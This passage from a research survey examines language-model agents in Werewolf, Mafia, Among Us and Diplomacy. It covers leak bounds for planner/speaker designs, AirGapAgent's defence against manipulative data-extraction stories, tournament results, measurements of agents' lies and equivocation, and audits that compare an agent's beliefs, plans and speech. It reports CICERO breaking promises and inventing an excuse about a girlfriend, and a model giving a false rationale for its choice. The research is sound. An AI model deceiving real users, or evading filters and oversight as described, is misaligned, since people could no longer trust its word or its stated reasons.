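The speaker works only from the instruction, the public facts and chance, so the speech adds no information about the secret once the instruction is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

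For example, suppose the other players consider Player 3 equally likely to be a werewolf or a villager, and the planner can give only two instructions, "accuse Player 8" and "accuse Player 5". The table shows what a listener could learn about Player 3's role from a speech that follows the instruction exactly.

| Chance of "accuse Player 8" for a werewolf | Chance for a villager | Information about the role | Best guess is right |
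|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits | 80% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 100% |

Errors by the speaker can only lower these figures. If the speaker names the wrong player one time in ten, the figure in the middle row falls to 0.17 bits, and the best guess is right 74% of the time.

In the top row, the planner treats both roles alike, so no speech can reveal the role. The speaker might still output "I am a werewolf" by mistake, but it would do so as often for a villager as for a werewolf, so a listener who understood the system would learn nothing from it.

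A speaker that sees the real role has no such protection. If it confesses in one of every ten werewolf speeches, the planner's even-handedness doesn't help. The average leak is only 0.05 bits, but each confession identifies the werewolf with certainty. Only an average leak of exactly zero rules out such confessions.

The bound also depends on everything the speaker receives. If it remembers earlier instructions, *M* has to include them. The instruction's wording matters too, because "pretend to be the Seer" reveals that the claim is false and "claim to be the Seer" does not. Wu and colleagues' table avoids this problem, but the prompt for their GPT speakers also gave the real role. Removing the role from the prompt would not have prevented Player 9's confession in their game log, because the confession came from the instruction itself.

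### What the planner still gives away

A planner rarely gives werewolves and villagers the same instructions, because the two roles have different goals. In the middle row of the table, one speech lets a listener guess the role correctly 80% of the time. If the planner chooses independently for each of five speeches, a listener who goes by the majority of the accusations will be right 94% of the time. A speaker that hasn't been told the role can't prevent this.

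The speaker may also be able to infer the role from its instructions. If the planner uses a certain tactic only for werewolves, an instruction to use that tactic tells the speaker the role, and a capable model might reveal it. This is consistent with the inequality, because the instruction contained the information.

Small differences between instructions can matter too. In The Chameleon, Karabag and colleagues proved that if the clues for any two words differ by a divergence of at most α, someone who hears only the informed players' clues can guess the secret with a probability of at most

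1/K + ((K − 1)/K) × √((N − 1)α)

With four players, 16 words and an α of just 0.01, this limit is about 22%, compared with 6% for a blind guess. The actual figure may be lower, but the clues have to be very similar for the theorem to guarantee much secrecy.

Bargaining agents have the same problem with prices. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes a buyer of health insurance whose agent uses cryptography to hide her $3,000 budget from the insurer. The insurer can still infer the budget from the pattern of the agent's offers. The paper proposes making the offers partly random, so that buyers with similar budgets behave similarly. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, this reduced the accuracy of the insurer's inferences by 43% to 50%, and 90.4% of the negotiations succeeded. The simulations used the paper's own model of bargaining, so a real opponent might learn more.

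Randomness also has a drawback in Werewolf. If a planner gives a werewolf exactly the same mix of instructions as a villager, the werewolf has to accuse fellow werewolves as often as a villager would. A good planner would presumably let the instructions reveal a little about the werewolf's role in order to protect the others.

### AirGapAgent: restricting what the talking model sees

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of restriction in personal-assistant agents, which answer questions on a user's behalf, for example to book a restaurant table. Each user had a made-up profile with 26 entries, including a phone number, medications and religious beliefs. An ordinary agent sees the whole profile and has to judge which questions to answer.

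AirGapAgent divides the work between two language models:

1. The user describes the task before the agent contacts anyone.
2. One model, the minimizer, reads the task and the full profile and selects the entries that the task requires.
3. The other model talks to the outside party and sees only those entries.
4. If the outside party asks for something else, the agent can ask the user for permission.

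The minimizer never receives messages from the outside party, so a clever question can't change what it selects. Such questions worked very well on the ordinary agent. In one example, the outside party claimed that aliens had invaded and would attack the Earth unless the agent revealed the user's age.

The table shows results for models from 2023 and 2024. "Useful answers" is the share of appropriate questions that the agent answered correctly when nobody was trying to trick it. "Protected under attack" is the share of inappropriate questions on which it kept the information private despite a manipulative story.

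| Model | Useful answers, full profile | Useful answers, AirGapAgent | Protected under attack, full profile | Protected under attack, AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 98.9% | 88.7% | 45.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 74.1% | 65.5% | 37.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 79.6% | 78.9% | 31.4% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 87.1% | 83.2% | 34.8% | 90.9% |

The restriction helped much less against plain questions. Gemini Ultra protected 94.4% of private entries when given the full profile, and AirGapAgent raised this to 97.2%. Withholding data therefore helps mainly when someone is pressing for it, as players do in Werewolf. The loss of useful answers ranged from under one percentage point for GPT-4 to about ten for Gemini Ultra. These are multiple-choice results on invented profiles, and Gemini Ultra itself labeled what was appropriate to share.

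The protection depends on which entries the minimizer passes on. In a harder set of tests, it wrongly passed on the user's name in 37% of cases and their age in half. Entries it was right to pass on could also reveal others, since an email address often contains a name. When the researchers described the task only by its general area, such as "health", rather than in full, the share of private entries the minimizer held back fell from 89.6% to 56.9%, and privacy fell from 96.8% to 68.6%.

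Later work has tried to make the selection more precise. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) presents an algorithm that searches for the smallest disclosure that still lets the receiving model do its job, and reports that people could usually disclose much less than they do. *Minim* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use web pages. Its small trained filter passed on 12.0% of a page's elements, compared with 27.6% for a prompted Llama-3-8B, and scored about half as high for exposing sensitive content (0.101 against 0.206). Prompted models kept slightly more of what the task needed. A much larger Llama model did only marginally better than Llama-3-8B.

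### What an uninformed speaker gets wrong

An assistant that lacks a piece of data can decline to answer or ask the user, but a werewolf's speaker has to keep talking and will make up whatever it hasn't been told. Suppose the speaker for Player 3 is told to claim to be the Seer. If someone asks whom he checked on the first night, the speaker has to invent an answer, which may contradict what he said the day before.

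The planner can prevent this by giving the speaker a complete cover story, with a false role and a list of false checks. The speaker's prompt would then be the same as a real Seer's, so nothing in it would contradict the lie. Public facts should stay in the prompt because they help the speaker avoid mistakes, as they did for CICERO, and every player already knows them.

However, a cover story doesn't protect Player 3's teammates. A speaker whose prompt describes an honest Seer has reason to look for werewolves. If Player 6 has behaved suspiciously, the speaker might add a well-argued accusation against him, because nothing in its prompt identifies him as a fellow werewolf. The Werewolf filter could let this through if the instruction doesn't mention Player 6.

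The planner could add "don't accuse Players 6 and 7", but this would again reveal most of the secret to the speaker. Less directly, it could give the speaker an opinion of every player, including false reasons to trust Player 6. This makes the instruction longer and leaves more room for mistakes, and the planner has to invent reasons that may not be possible to represent in its table.

Alternatively, a filter that has the secret could check an uninformed speaker's drafts and reject any that accuse a teammate. This prevents those accusations, but the inequality no longer holds, because the secret now influences which draft the others hear. Suppose the speaker would accuse Player 6 in 20% of its drafts, whatever Player 3's role. Player 3 would then accuse Player 6 in one speech out of five as a villager, but never as a werewolf. A listener who initially gave Player 3 a 50% chance of being a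 werewolf should raise that to about 75% after five speeches without an accusation. That is still much better for Player 3 than confessing, and human werewolves who protect their teammates run the same risk.

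## Models that plan for themselves, 2025–2026

Reasoning models write private reasoning before they answer, so one model can now plan what to say and then word it. A reasoning model playing Player 3 in Werewolf might decide in private to claim to be the Seer, vouch for Player 9 and accuse Player 8. It then writes the speech with that reasoning still in its context. MaKTO did something similar for Werewolf with a short outline, but reasoning models plan in free text and for any task.

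The same weights produce the plan and the speech, so training that improves one can also change the other. By contrast, Wu and colleagues did not use rewards for winning to train their agent's speaker.

When a reasoning model writes its speech, its context also contains its role, its teammates' names and its notes on how to deceive everyone else. A separate speaker's prompt can leave this information out, but hiding it from a reasoning model requires a second run with a clean prompt.

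A general-purpose model has usually had little practice at the game. Wu and colleagues' planner learned from recorded games and self-play which claims tend to win, but a reasoning model has to work out a strategy from general knowledge, unless someone trains it on the results of games, as Ye and colleagues did with MaKTO. A reasoning model's plan isn't limited to a table of permitted claims, though, so it can include the reasons for an accusation, which a separate speaker often has to make up.

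### The argument from delay

In *Verbal Werewolf*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that modern models can play Werewolf without outside decision-making modules, and that such modules make the game too slow for people to enjoy. Their agents speak aloud in the voices of eight celebrities. Each agent gets a short prompt with its role, its possible actions, the reply format and a few rules. A werewolf's prompt also includes its teammates' names and an instruction to mislead the others without revealing itself.

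The program passes each half sentence to a speech synthesizer as the model writes it, so the agent starts talking before the reply is finished. Fan and colleagues noticed a delay only in the first few sentences of a discussion. After that, the audio generally took longer to play than the next sentences took to produce.

The same argument counts against long private reasoning. The researchers chose DeepSeek V3 over DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company, because R1 took longer to answer. V3 had learned some of its reasoning ability from R1, but the researchers' agents still do most of their planning as they speak.

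Fan and colleagues report impressions of cautious Seers and persuasive werewolves from test games. They give no win rates and didn't compare their agents with any that had a planner. Smaller models repeated themselves and often forgot their special abilities. One version of V3 judged players by the celebrities they were playing, and suspected "Jack Ma" because the real one is a businessman. Wu and colleagues' planner receives claims and votes but no famous names, so it couldn't have made this mistake.

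### Leading models in 2026

Tournaments provide more evidence of what models can do alone. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes about 31,500 games of Werewolf among models that five companies offered in February 2026. Each game has two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four villagers. At every decision, the model receives a log of all the information available to its role, and it writes private reasoning along with its action. It has no special training for the game, no tools and no outside planner. If the log grows too long, the program drops the oldest quarter, so the model can lose the record of its own early claims.

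According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings when the platform added Werewolf. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.4 entered in first place in April 2026, narrowly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Clocktower Radio, an online leaderboard for a game between a good team and an evil one, ranks Kimi K2.6 first. Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, but it had played only 34 matches. Its rating, 1747 ± 105, overlaps with those of every other model in the top ten.

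The leaderboard also allows a rough test of private planning, because it lists GPT-5.2 at two settings, "medium" and "low", which presumably control how much the model reasons. GPT-5.2 won 63% of its games as evil at the medium setting and 44% at the low setting. As good, it won 76% at medium and 70% at low. It played 82 matches at medium and 64 at low, so these differences could be chance, but they suggest that extra reasoning may help deceivers more than it helps their opponents.

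None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. The rankings also include no agents with a trained planner, so they can't show whether such a planner would still help.

Language models may be worse at working out who is lying than at speaking. *CaM-Wolf* (2026), a paper on training a Werewolf agent to reason better, reports that werewolves won far more often than villagers with every model and prompt tested. When the researchers asked agents to name everyone's role after the second round of discussion, even the best agent was right 32.6% of the time.

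### What added structure contributes

*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni et al., 2026) describes a competition that drew 944 agents from 76 teams. One of its games, Secret Mafia, is similar to Werewolf and has six players: two mafia members, a doctor, a detective and two villagers. Open models with up to 9 billion parameters competed in a separate division.

The winner of that division, from the team RLGaming, uses Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Its prompt begins with hard rules against revealing the agent's identity or repeating itself. Before the agent speaks, a separate step summarizes what the others have just said in one to three sentences and guesses each player's role in one line. The team then fine-tuned the model on more than 100 games played by a much larger model, gpt-oss-120B.

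The final rankings are weak evidence of how well this works, because so many opponents broke the rules. At least one opponent made an error in 129 of the winning agent's 130 games, and an opponent's error ended 61 of them. Tests in which a team changed its own agent one step at a time are more useful.

| Agent | Change | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming, Qwen3-8B | Stricter prompt | 21.7% | 25.0% |
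| | Memory and deduction step | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| | Fine-tuning on the larger model's games | 16.7% | 45.0% |
| RLGaming, GPT-5 nano | Cleaner record of the game | 52% | 62% |
| | Written beliefs, aims and plan | 62% | 70% |
| | Lessons from practice games | 70% | 78% |
| Two-agent design, GPT-5 mini | Strategy advice in the prompt | 15.0% | 31.6% |
| | Separate agent to assess the players | 31.6% | 70.0% |

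The Qwen percentages are consistent with 60 games per version. If that was the sample size, adding the memory and deduction step reduced wins by five, which could be chance, and fine-tuning increased them by 17, which almost certainly wasn't. RLGaming concluded that the untrained model couldn't use the extra structure, but reported no test of a fine-tuned model without the memory and deduction step, so fine-tuning alone may explain the improvement.

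The test of the GPT-5 nano agent comes closest to isolating the effect of a plan. Before acting, the agent writes down its beliefs about each player, its current aims and what it intends to do. This step raised its win rate by 8 percentage points, about as much as a cleaner record of the game or the lessons from practice. The win rates are consistent with 50 games per version. If so, each change added only four or five wins, and any one of those gains could be luck. The combined gain of 13 wins is less likely to be. Most of the improvement came in the villager games, where the win rate rose from 16% to 60%. As mafia, the agent won 88% to 96% of the time in every version.

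In the two-agent design, one agent estimates every player's role and its confidence in each estimate. The other reads this assessment, chooses a strategy and writes the speech. The design separates judging the other players from planning, but not planning from wording. The win percentages are consistent with 3, 6 and 14 wins in about 20 games per version. The increase from 6 to 14 is probably real despite the small sample, and GPT-5 mini already reasons before it answers.

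The winner of the unlimited division, Revac_8, also has one agent review the players in private and another act on the review. Another component picks a tone, such as aggressive, withdrawn or contrarian, much as earlier planners picked a tactic label. Revac_8's designers considered tone a strategic choice because a correct deduction may persuade no one if it sounds robotic.

A much simpler measure helped prevent leaks. The team Tungsten, which came second among the small models, first had Qwen3-8B write its reply directly, and its mafia players frequently revealed their role. In the next version, the model wrote its analysis in a private block, and a program sent only the public part to the other players. *MINDGAMES* reports that this solved the problem without fine-tuning, but it gives no leak rates. The program can't stop the model from repeating a secret in the public part.

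The DeceptionNet team built a separate planner of the older kind, a small network that chose a target and one of eight moves, such as accusing someone or claiming a role. Another component put the choice into words, using templates or a language model. Reinforcement learning through self-play made the planner worse, and the team partly blamed leaks, in which the language model sometimes gave away a player's role and the listener picked this up. The planner then learned from a signal that had nothing to do with its own choices. Wu and colleagues had avoided this problem by leaving the speaker out of practice games. DeceptionNet abandoned self-play and entered a planner that had only imitated 300 artificial examples.

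### Reactive and layered planning

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests planning separately from memory and prompting. Its agents play a version of Among Us inside Minecraft. Two imposters secretly kill the other players, while six crewmates try to finish their tasks. When someone finds a body or calls an emergency, everyone meets to talk and vote.

With reactive planning, an imposter decides what to do one step at a time. With layered planning, the same model first writes a long-term strategy and then chooses each step to fit it. Neither version has an outside planner. The researchers also compared two kinds of memory, two prompts, and play with and without reflection after meetings. They tested all 16 combinations in 192 games, using GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B.

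Layered planning raised the imposters' win rate by 9.4 percentage points over reactive planning, which works out to 48 wins in 96 games instead of 39. Ahn and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.096 from a one-sided test, which checks only whether layered planning was better. A two-sided test would give about 0.19, so the gain could easily be chance.

Reflection after meetings had an effect of about the same size. For memory, a plain record of recent events tended to work better than having a model maintain beliefs about each player, though this difference, too, could be due to chance. Which prompt worked better depended on the model.

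Layered planning seemed to lead the imposters to make more false statements in meetings, such as invented eyewitness reports and claims that backed up a fellow imposter. The better-performing settings for memory, reflection and prompting were mostly associated with more skilful killing and escaping. But talk seldom decided these games outright. Of the crewmates' 105 wins, 98 came from finishing their tasks and only 7 from voting out both imposters.

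### Evasion, lies and detection

Models may now be about as hard to catch deceiving others as people are, but the main comparison uses older models. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2025), copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played 35 games of Mafia with each other. GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, then read transcripts of these games and of 28 games between people, and guessed which two players in each game were the mafia.

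| Transcripts | At least one correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 8.1% |
| People | 58.6% | 12.6% |
| Random guesses, GPT-4o games | 37.8% | 2.2% |
| Random guesses, human games | 40.3% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people. But the gap is small, and the averages count each game once for every day the detector read. On the fourth day the order reversed, with 78% for GPT-4o and 62.5% for people, but only nine GPT-4o games and eight human games had lasted that long.

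The models also wrote far more than the people, about 29,500 words per game compared with about 430, by the paper's averages. The researchers doubt that the length confused the detector, since it did better as it read more days of a game. But copies of one model are likely to write alike whatever their role, which would make a mafia member hard to pick out even if it were not especially good at deception.

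Models can also mislead without stating anything false. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us with Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024. Before each action, the model condensed its memory and wrote out its thinking. Another model, Gemini, labeled 91.2% of the deceptive remarks as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language), 2.2% as false statements, and 0.7% as leaving out an important fact. The rest were unclassifiable.

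None of these kinds of deception reliably predicted who won. Equivocation was more common in games where players voted out more people, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But those games probably had more meetings, and therefore more remarks of every kind.

Ahn and colleagues found almost the opposite. In their 192 games, a model labeled about 4,500 deceptive acts in the imposters' speech and voting, about 92% of them as false statements and little more than 1% as equivocation. Their models were newer, and half of the imposter versions were prompted with worked examples of deception. The categories also differed, since Ahn and colleagues counted every deceptive counter-accusation as a falsehood. The two studies suggest that a preference for evasion isn't a fixed trait of language models, though several teams in *MINDGAMES* still found their models reluctant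 to lie outright as mafia.

Neither study counted how often an agent exposed its own role, so they can't show whether private planning has reduced self-incrimination. There is some reason to doubt that it has, since He and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's informed players in Chameleon often named the secret word while explaining their suspicions.

### Choosing when to speak

In most of these games, the program gives each player a turn, but in a live conversation an agent also has to decide whether to speak, and silence can look as suspicious as a bad answer.

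Kao and colleagues had their agents decide whether to speak before composing a message. One prompt had the model choose between sending a message and waiting, and a second had it write the message.

Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, reversed the order for a Werewolf contest that allows each agent four messages a day. Their agent starts thinking when someone else speaks or after about ten seconds of silence. It then works as follows:

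1. It retrieves relevant strategy notes and its own earlier thoughts.
2. It writes one quick reaction and three more considered thoughts, each a short instruction for a possible message.
3. It scores each thought from 1 to 5. The criteria include whether the message would be useful and timely, and whether it might leak a secret or contradict something the agent has said.
4. It works out whose turn it is. If someone has addressed the agent, it always replies. If the floor is open, it needs a considered thought that scores at least 4.0, and it needs 4.3 to interrupt. Sometimes it uses the quick reaction when no considered thought scores high enough.
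5. It turns the chosen thought into a message.

The agent checks for leaks before it writes the message, whereas the Werewolf filter checks the finished draft. Checking before writing could stop a bad plan early, but it can't catch a leak that the speaker adds later.

Ten people watched replays of games played by this agent and by a simpler one that decided whether to speak based on whose turn it was and some randomness. They gave the new agent higher average ratings on all six questions, including 5.0 against 4.3 out of 7 for how engaged the players seemed, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When asked which set of games felt more natural, four people chose the simpler agent's, three chose the new agent's and three saw no difference.

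Viewers often liked the new agent's arguments, but their most frequent complaint was that players ignored direct questions, even when an answer could have cleared them of suspicion. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to delay, because their agent calls a language model five times before it speaks and the simpler agent calls it twice. In one game, an agent playing a werewolf called George used a silence to prepare a question for another player. Just 0.2 seconds before his message appeared, someone asked George to explain himself and say how he would vote. His message didn't address the request, so he seemed to be dodging it.

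### Speaking before the plan is ready

Having a fast model write the replies while a slower one reasons can reduce the delay, as in Google DeepMind's Talker-Reasoner design from 2024. This separates the planner from the speaker again, but the speaker no longer waits for the planner. If the slow model hasn't finished, the fast one has to use an older plan or reply without one.

Suppose someone asks Player 3 for his role, and the fast model immediately answers that he is a villager. A few seconds later, the slow model produces a plan in which he claims to be the Seer. He has to give up the stronger strategy or explain why he changed his story. A program could limit the fast model to noncommittal remarks until the plan arrives, but a vague reply to a direct question may look evasive.

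Templates are another way to answer quickly. In DeceptionNet's agent, templates produced a reply in less than a second, while a language model took 30 to 50 seconds. The team used the templates in the competition.

Speaking early also makes drafts harder to check. In *Verbal Werewolf*, the first half of a sentence goes to the synthesizer before the model has written the rest, so a filter that needs a complete draft would run too late. If a werewolf began with "Player 5, whom we killed", the word "we" would reveal its role to the other players before the filter could run. After the opening sentences, finished audio usually waits in a queue while earlier audio plays. A program could check each sentence during that wait, and delay only the opening of the speech until it has been checked.

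## What the plan reveals about the agent's intentions

In a divided agent, the instruction records what the planner chose for the speaker to say. If developers save it along with the speech, anyone responsible for checking the agent can see whether the planner chose a false statement or the speaker made an error. In the Werewolf game log, for example, Player 9's confession came from the instruction, while the false remark about the Hunter came from GPT-4, the speaker.

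To call a planned statement a lie, the overseer also needs to know what the agent took to be true. Wu and colleagues' planner provides an estimate of this by predicting every player's real role, separately from its instruction to the speaker. They included these predictions to show what the planner had inferred, which may differ from the content of the instruction.

### Comparing belief, instruction and speech

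Suppose an agent tells the village that Player 8 is a werewolf, when Player 8 is the Seer. The speech alone doesn't show why the agent said this, but the saved records could narrow down the possible reasons.

| Planner's prediction for Player 8 | Instruction about Player 8 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Seer | Werewolf | The planner chose a lie |
| Werewolf | Werewolf | The planner made an honest mistake |
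| Seer | Seer | The speaker contradicted the instruction |
| Seer | Nothing | The speaker added the accusation |

Player 3's accusation belongs in the top row. He knows who his fellow werewolves are, so he can be certain that Player 8 isn't one of them.

The training method gives the planner no reason to misreport its predictions. The loss for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the planner gave to the player's real role. Suppose that in situations like this one, Player 8 turns out to be the Seer 70% of the time. If the planner gives this a probability of p, its average loss is

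−0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p is 0.7. The planner therefore does best by predicting what it has learned to expect, whatever it tells the speaker to say.

However, this loss rewards accurate predictions whether or not they explain the instruction. The planner might correctly identify Player 8 as the Seer but accuse him only because human werewolves often accuse players in his position. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's reasoning may not be easy for people to interpret. The predictions are also probabilities, so if the planner assigns about equal probability to Player 8 being the Seer or a werewolf, an accusation is neither clearly a lie nor clearly an honest mistake.

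Wu and colleagues tested the planner from the villagers' point of view in about 1,200 situations from human games. It identified the special roles better than the GPT models did, and its accuracy improved from day to day, while theirs mostly declined. Its role predictions are therefore informative, but the test doesn't show whether the planner relies on them when it writes an instruction.

An overseer could also save the drafts that the filter rejects, to see how often the speaker strays from the instruction and on which subjects. The filter doesn't compare the instruction with the role predictions, so it allows planned lies, which a Werewolf agent needs to tell. To count those lies, an overseer would have to add that comparison.

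### Two definitions of honesty

CICERO's planner couldn't make the speaker lie in this way, because the speaker always received the orders that CICERO meant to play at that moment. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore described the agent as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. In a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, team members posting as MetaAI_Official wrote that CICERO "does not intentionally lie", although it might change its mind about its moves. Andrew Goff, one of the team's Diplomacy experts, added that they could see CICERO meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

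*AI Deception* drew the opposite conclusion from transcripts of CICERO's games. As France, CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In the same game, it promised to protect England after arranging an invasion with Germany. Playing as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When a technical failure took CICERO offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

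CICERO's makers consider a message honest if it matches the orders that CICERO plans to play when it sends the message. *AI Deception* requires an honest commitment to be not only sincere when made but also kept. It defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require a system to have beliefs or intentions of its own. A series of sincere promises can therefore count as deception if the agent regularly breaks them to its own advantage.

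### One promise, message by message

The planned betrayal of England shows how far apart these definitions can be. *AI Deception* reports the exchange roughly as follows:

1. CICERO, playing France, proposes to Germany that one of them invade England's position in the North Sea. Germany agrees to do it.
2. CICERO offers to support England in the North Sea, and England accepts.
3. CICERO writes to Germany: "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

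*AI Deception* argues that a change of mind can't explain this, because CICERO offered the alliance only after planning the invasion with Germany. But CICERO recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so the plan could have changed more than once. *we need to talk about cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers this possibility. When CICERO wrote to England, its latest plan may have included an order to support the North Sea. After England accepted, the planner ran again and may have dropped that order. Each message would then have matched the plan at the time it was sent.

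England's acceptance could even have caused the change. Suppose that before the offer, CICERO's expected score is 0.150 if it supports England and 0.145 if it helps Germany. It plans to support England and tells England so. Once England accepts, the planner predicts that England will rely on the support and move its other units away. The expected score is now 0.165 for helping Germany and 0.152 for supporting England.

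CICERO's rule for choosing orders slightly favors those that fit its conversations. If the imitation model assigns the betrayal a probability 20 times lower than that of the promised support, the betrayal's score falls by 0.003 × log 20, or about 0.009, relative to the support's. The betrayal still scores higher, at 0.156 to 0.152. These figures are invented, but CICERO used this calculation. The promise to England was sincere because it accurately reported CICERO's plan at the time, but it was worthless because England's reply then changed the plan.

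CICERO's design didn't require it to keep to a plan or to warn England when the plan changed. The filter that estimated how much each message would hurt CICERO's position would probably have made a warning less likely, since England could have used it to prepare a defence.

Another explanation is that CICERO never planned to support England. The speaker may have written a reassuring message that contradicted the plan, and the intent filter may have let it through. The messages and moves fit both explanations, but a log of the intents could distinguish them by showing whether CICERO's planned orders included the support when it wrote to England. Goff's remark suggests that the team had looked at such records, but he was describing CICERO in general, not this game.

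An intent log wouldn't be enough to explain everything CICERO said. The most incriminating words in the exchange are "England thinks I'm supporting him", but an intent contains only orders for CICERO and the recipient, not a third player's beliefs. The speaker had access to CICERO's conversations with all six opponents, so it may have added this remark itself. Nothing in an intent corresponds to the story about the girlfriend either, so the speaker almost certainly made it up.

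CICERO's excuse to Russia is harder to judge. When Russia asked why Austria had attacked, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. The planner predicted every player's moves, so a saved prediction could show whether this was true. But the speaker didn't receive predictions from earlier turns, so even if the answer was correct, it was probably a guess.

### Sincere messages and broken promises

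*we need to talk about cicero* accepts that every message might have matched the agent's plan at the time, but calls it absurd to judge deception that way. It compares two people who back out of sharing a flat. One has already signed for another place but keeps pretending to be interested. The other wants to share, then unexpectedly gets a job in another town. The essay counts only the second as a change of mind, and adds that a considerate person would promptly tell the prospective flatmate. It argues that an intention must have some stability, and that the useful test is whether an agent's messages and moves together mislead another player in a way that harms that player.

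An engineer looking for a fault still needs the makers' narrower definition, because there are two possible faults and the remedy for one would do little for the other. If the speaker contradicted the plan, the speaker or filter needs to be improved. If the plan changed, the planner needs a stronger incentive to keep the agent's promises.

England mainly needs to know how often CICERO keeps its word. An overseer could measure this by comparing the orders in each message's intent with those that CICERO finally submitted. Wongkamjan and colleagues made a rougher comparison from the messages themselves, and found that CICERO broke commitments somewhat less often than people did. This is compatible with the betrayals in *AI Deception*, because those are examples and don't show how common betrayal was.

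CICERO's messages usually matched its plans at the time, but it later changed some of its moves. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, who worked with Wongkamjan, says that the messages are "not reflective of what it's actually doing". This describes the changed moves more fairly than the original plans, for which it is too strong.

One way to make promises more reliable is to stop the planner from changing them. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), agents negotiate joint plans as binding contracts. Such a contract prevents the change of plan that may have led CICERO to break its promise to England, but ordinary Diplomacy has no binding agreements.

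### An audit of Werewolf agents

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) is a much larger attempt to compare beliefs with behavior. The researchers ran 1,080 nine-player games with the language model deepseek-chat. They recorded every speech, vote and night action, along with each agent's beliefs about the other players' roles and the event that caused each change in those beliefs.

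These beliefs didn't come from the language model. A separate program calculated them from what each agent was allowed to know. For each event, it changed the log-odds of a role, log(p/(1 − p)), by

weight of the evidence × direction × credibility of the source

Suppose an agent gives Player 5 a 30% chance of being a werewolf, and someone accuses him. If the accusation has a weight of 1 and the accuser's credibility is 0.5, the probability rises to 41%. If the accuser is fully credible, it rises to 54%. An overseer can therefore trace each change to its cause, although the researchers chose the weights by hand and don't claim that the resulting probabilities are accurate.

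In some games, the agents' prompts included a summary of these beliefs. The table shows how often the good side won, and how often an agent's action matched the leading suspect in the beliefs it had seen.

| Who saw the beliefs | Games | Good side won | Action matched the leading suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | – |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% | 20.7% |
| Good players only | 150 | 25.3% | 37.0% |
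| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 9.2% |

The good side won far more often when everyone saw the beliefs, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Yet the agents acted on the leading suspect only about one time in five.

The werewolves probably account for part of this gap. They know who their teammates are, so their leading "suspect" is usually a fellow werewolf, whom they have little reason to attack. The beliefs often gave the good players little guidance. When only the good players saw the beliefs, the program rated real werewolves just 4.3 percentage points more suspicious, on average, than other players. So an agent that chose the second suspect instead of the first didn't necessarily ignore the evidence.

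Gao and colleagues distinguish between harmful, justified and strategic departures from the beliefs. A werewolf departs strategically, for example, when it votes against a teammate to seem innocent. They haven't yet sorted the recorded departures into these types on a large scale. Their comparison also covers votes and powers such as poisoning but not the claims in speeches, so it can't show how often the agents lied.

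The audit helped locate a change in behavior. When nobody saw the beliefs, Witches used their poison in 29 of 200 games and poisoned a good player 22 times. When everyone saw them, Witches used it in 11 games and poisoned a good player four times. They poisoned seven werewolves in both conditions, so the improvement came from poisoning fewer good players.

The logs also showed that the language model never failed to respond in either set of games, so failed responses can't explain the higher win rate. But the logs couldn't show why the beliefs helped. Giving them only to the werewolves helped the good side more than giving them only to the good players, which is hard to explain if beliefs simply help whoever reads them. Even when no player saw the beliefs, the prompt kept a structure designed for them, which may have affected play. Gao and colleagues propose two further tests, one with shuffled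 beliefs and one with a prompt that doesn't mention beliefs.

In another version, agents were told more firmly to follow the leading suspect. The share of matching actions rose only from 25.0% to 28.0%, and the good side's win rate fell from 41.2% to 36.2%. With 80 games per version, the drop in win rate could be due to chance, but the instruction clearly had little effect on the agents' actions.

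### When a plan is poor evidence

An agent's written plan may not be the cause of what it says. *AI Deception* cites an experiment in which a model gave an elaborate explanation for choosing a crime suspect, although measurements showed that it had chosen by race. A reasoning model's private plan could similarly be a justification for something it would have said anyway.

A more direct test is to change the plan and check whether the speech changes. CICERO's speaker passed a simple version of this test, since it wrote different messages when Bakhtin and colleagues changed the intent but kept the same board. Engineers could run the same test on an agent with learned codes, but they still couldn't read the code to learn whether the planner had intended a lie.

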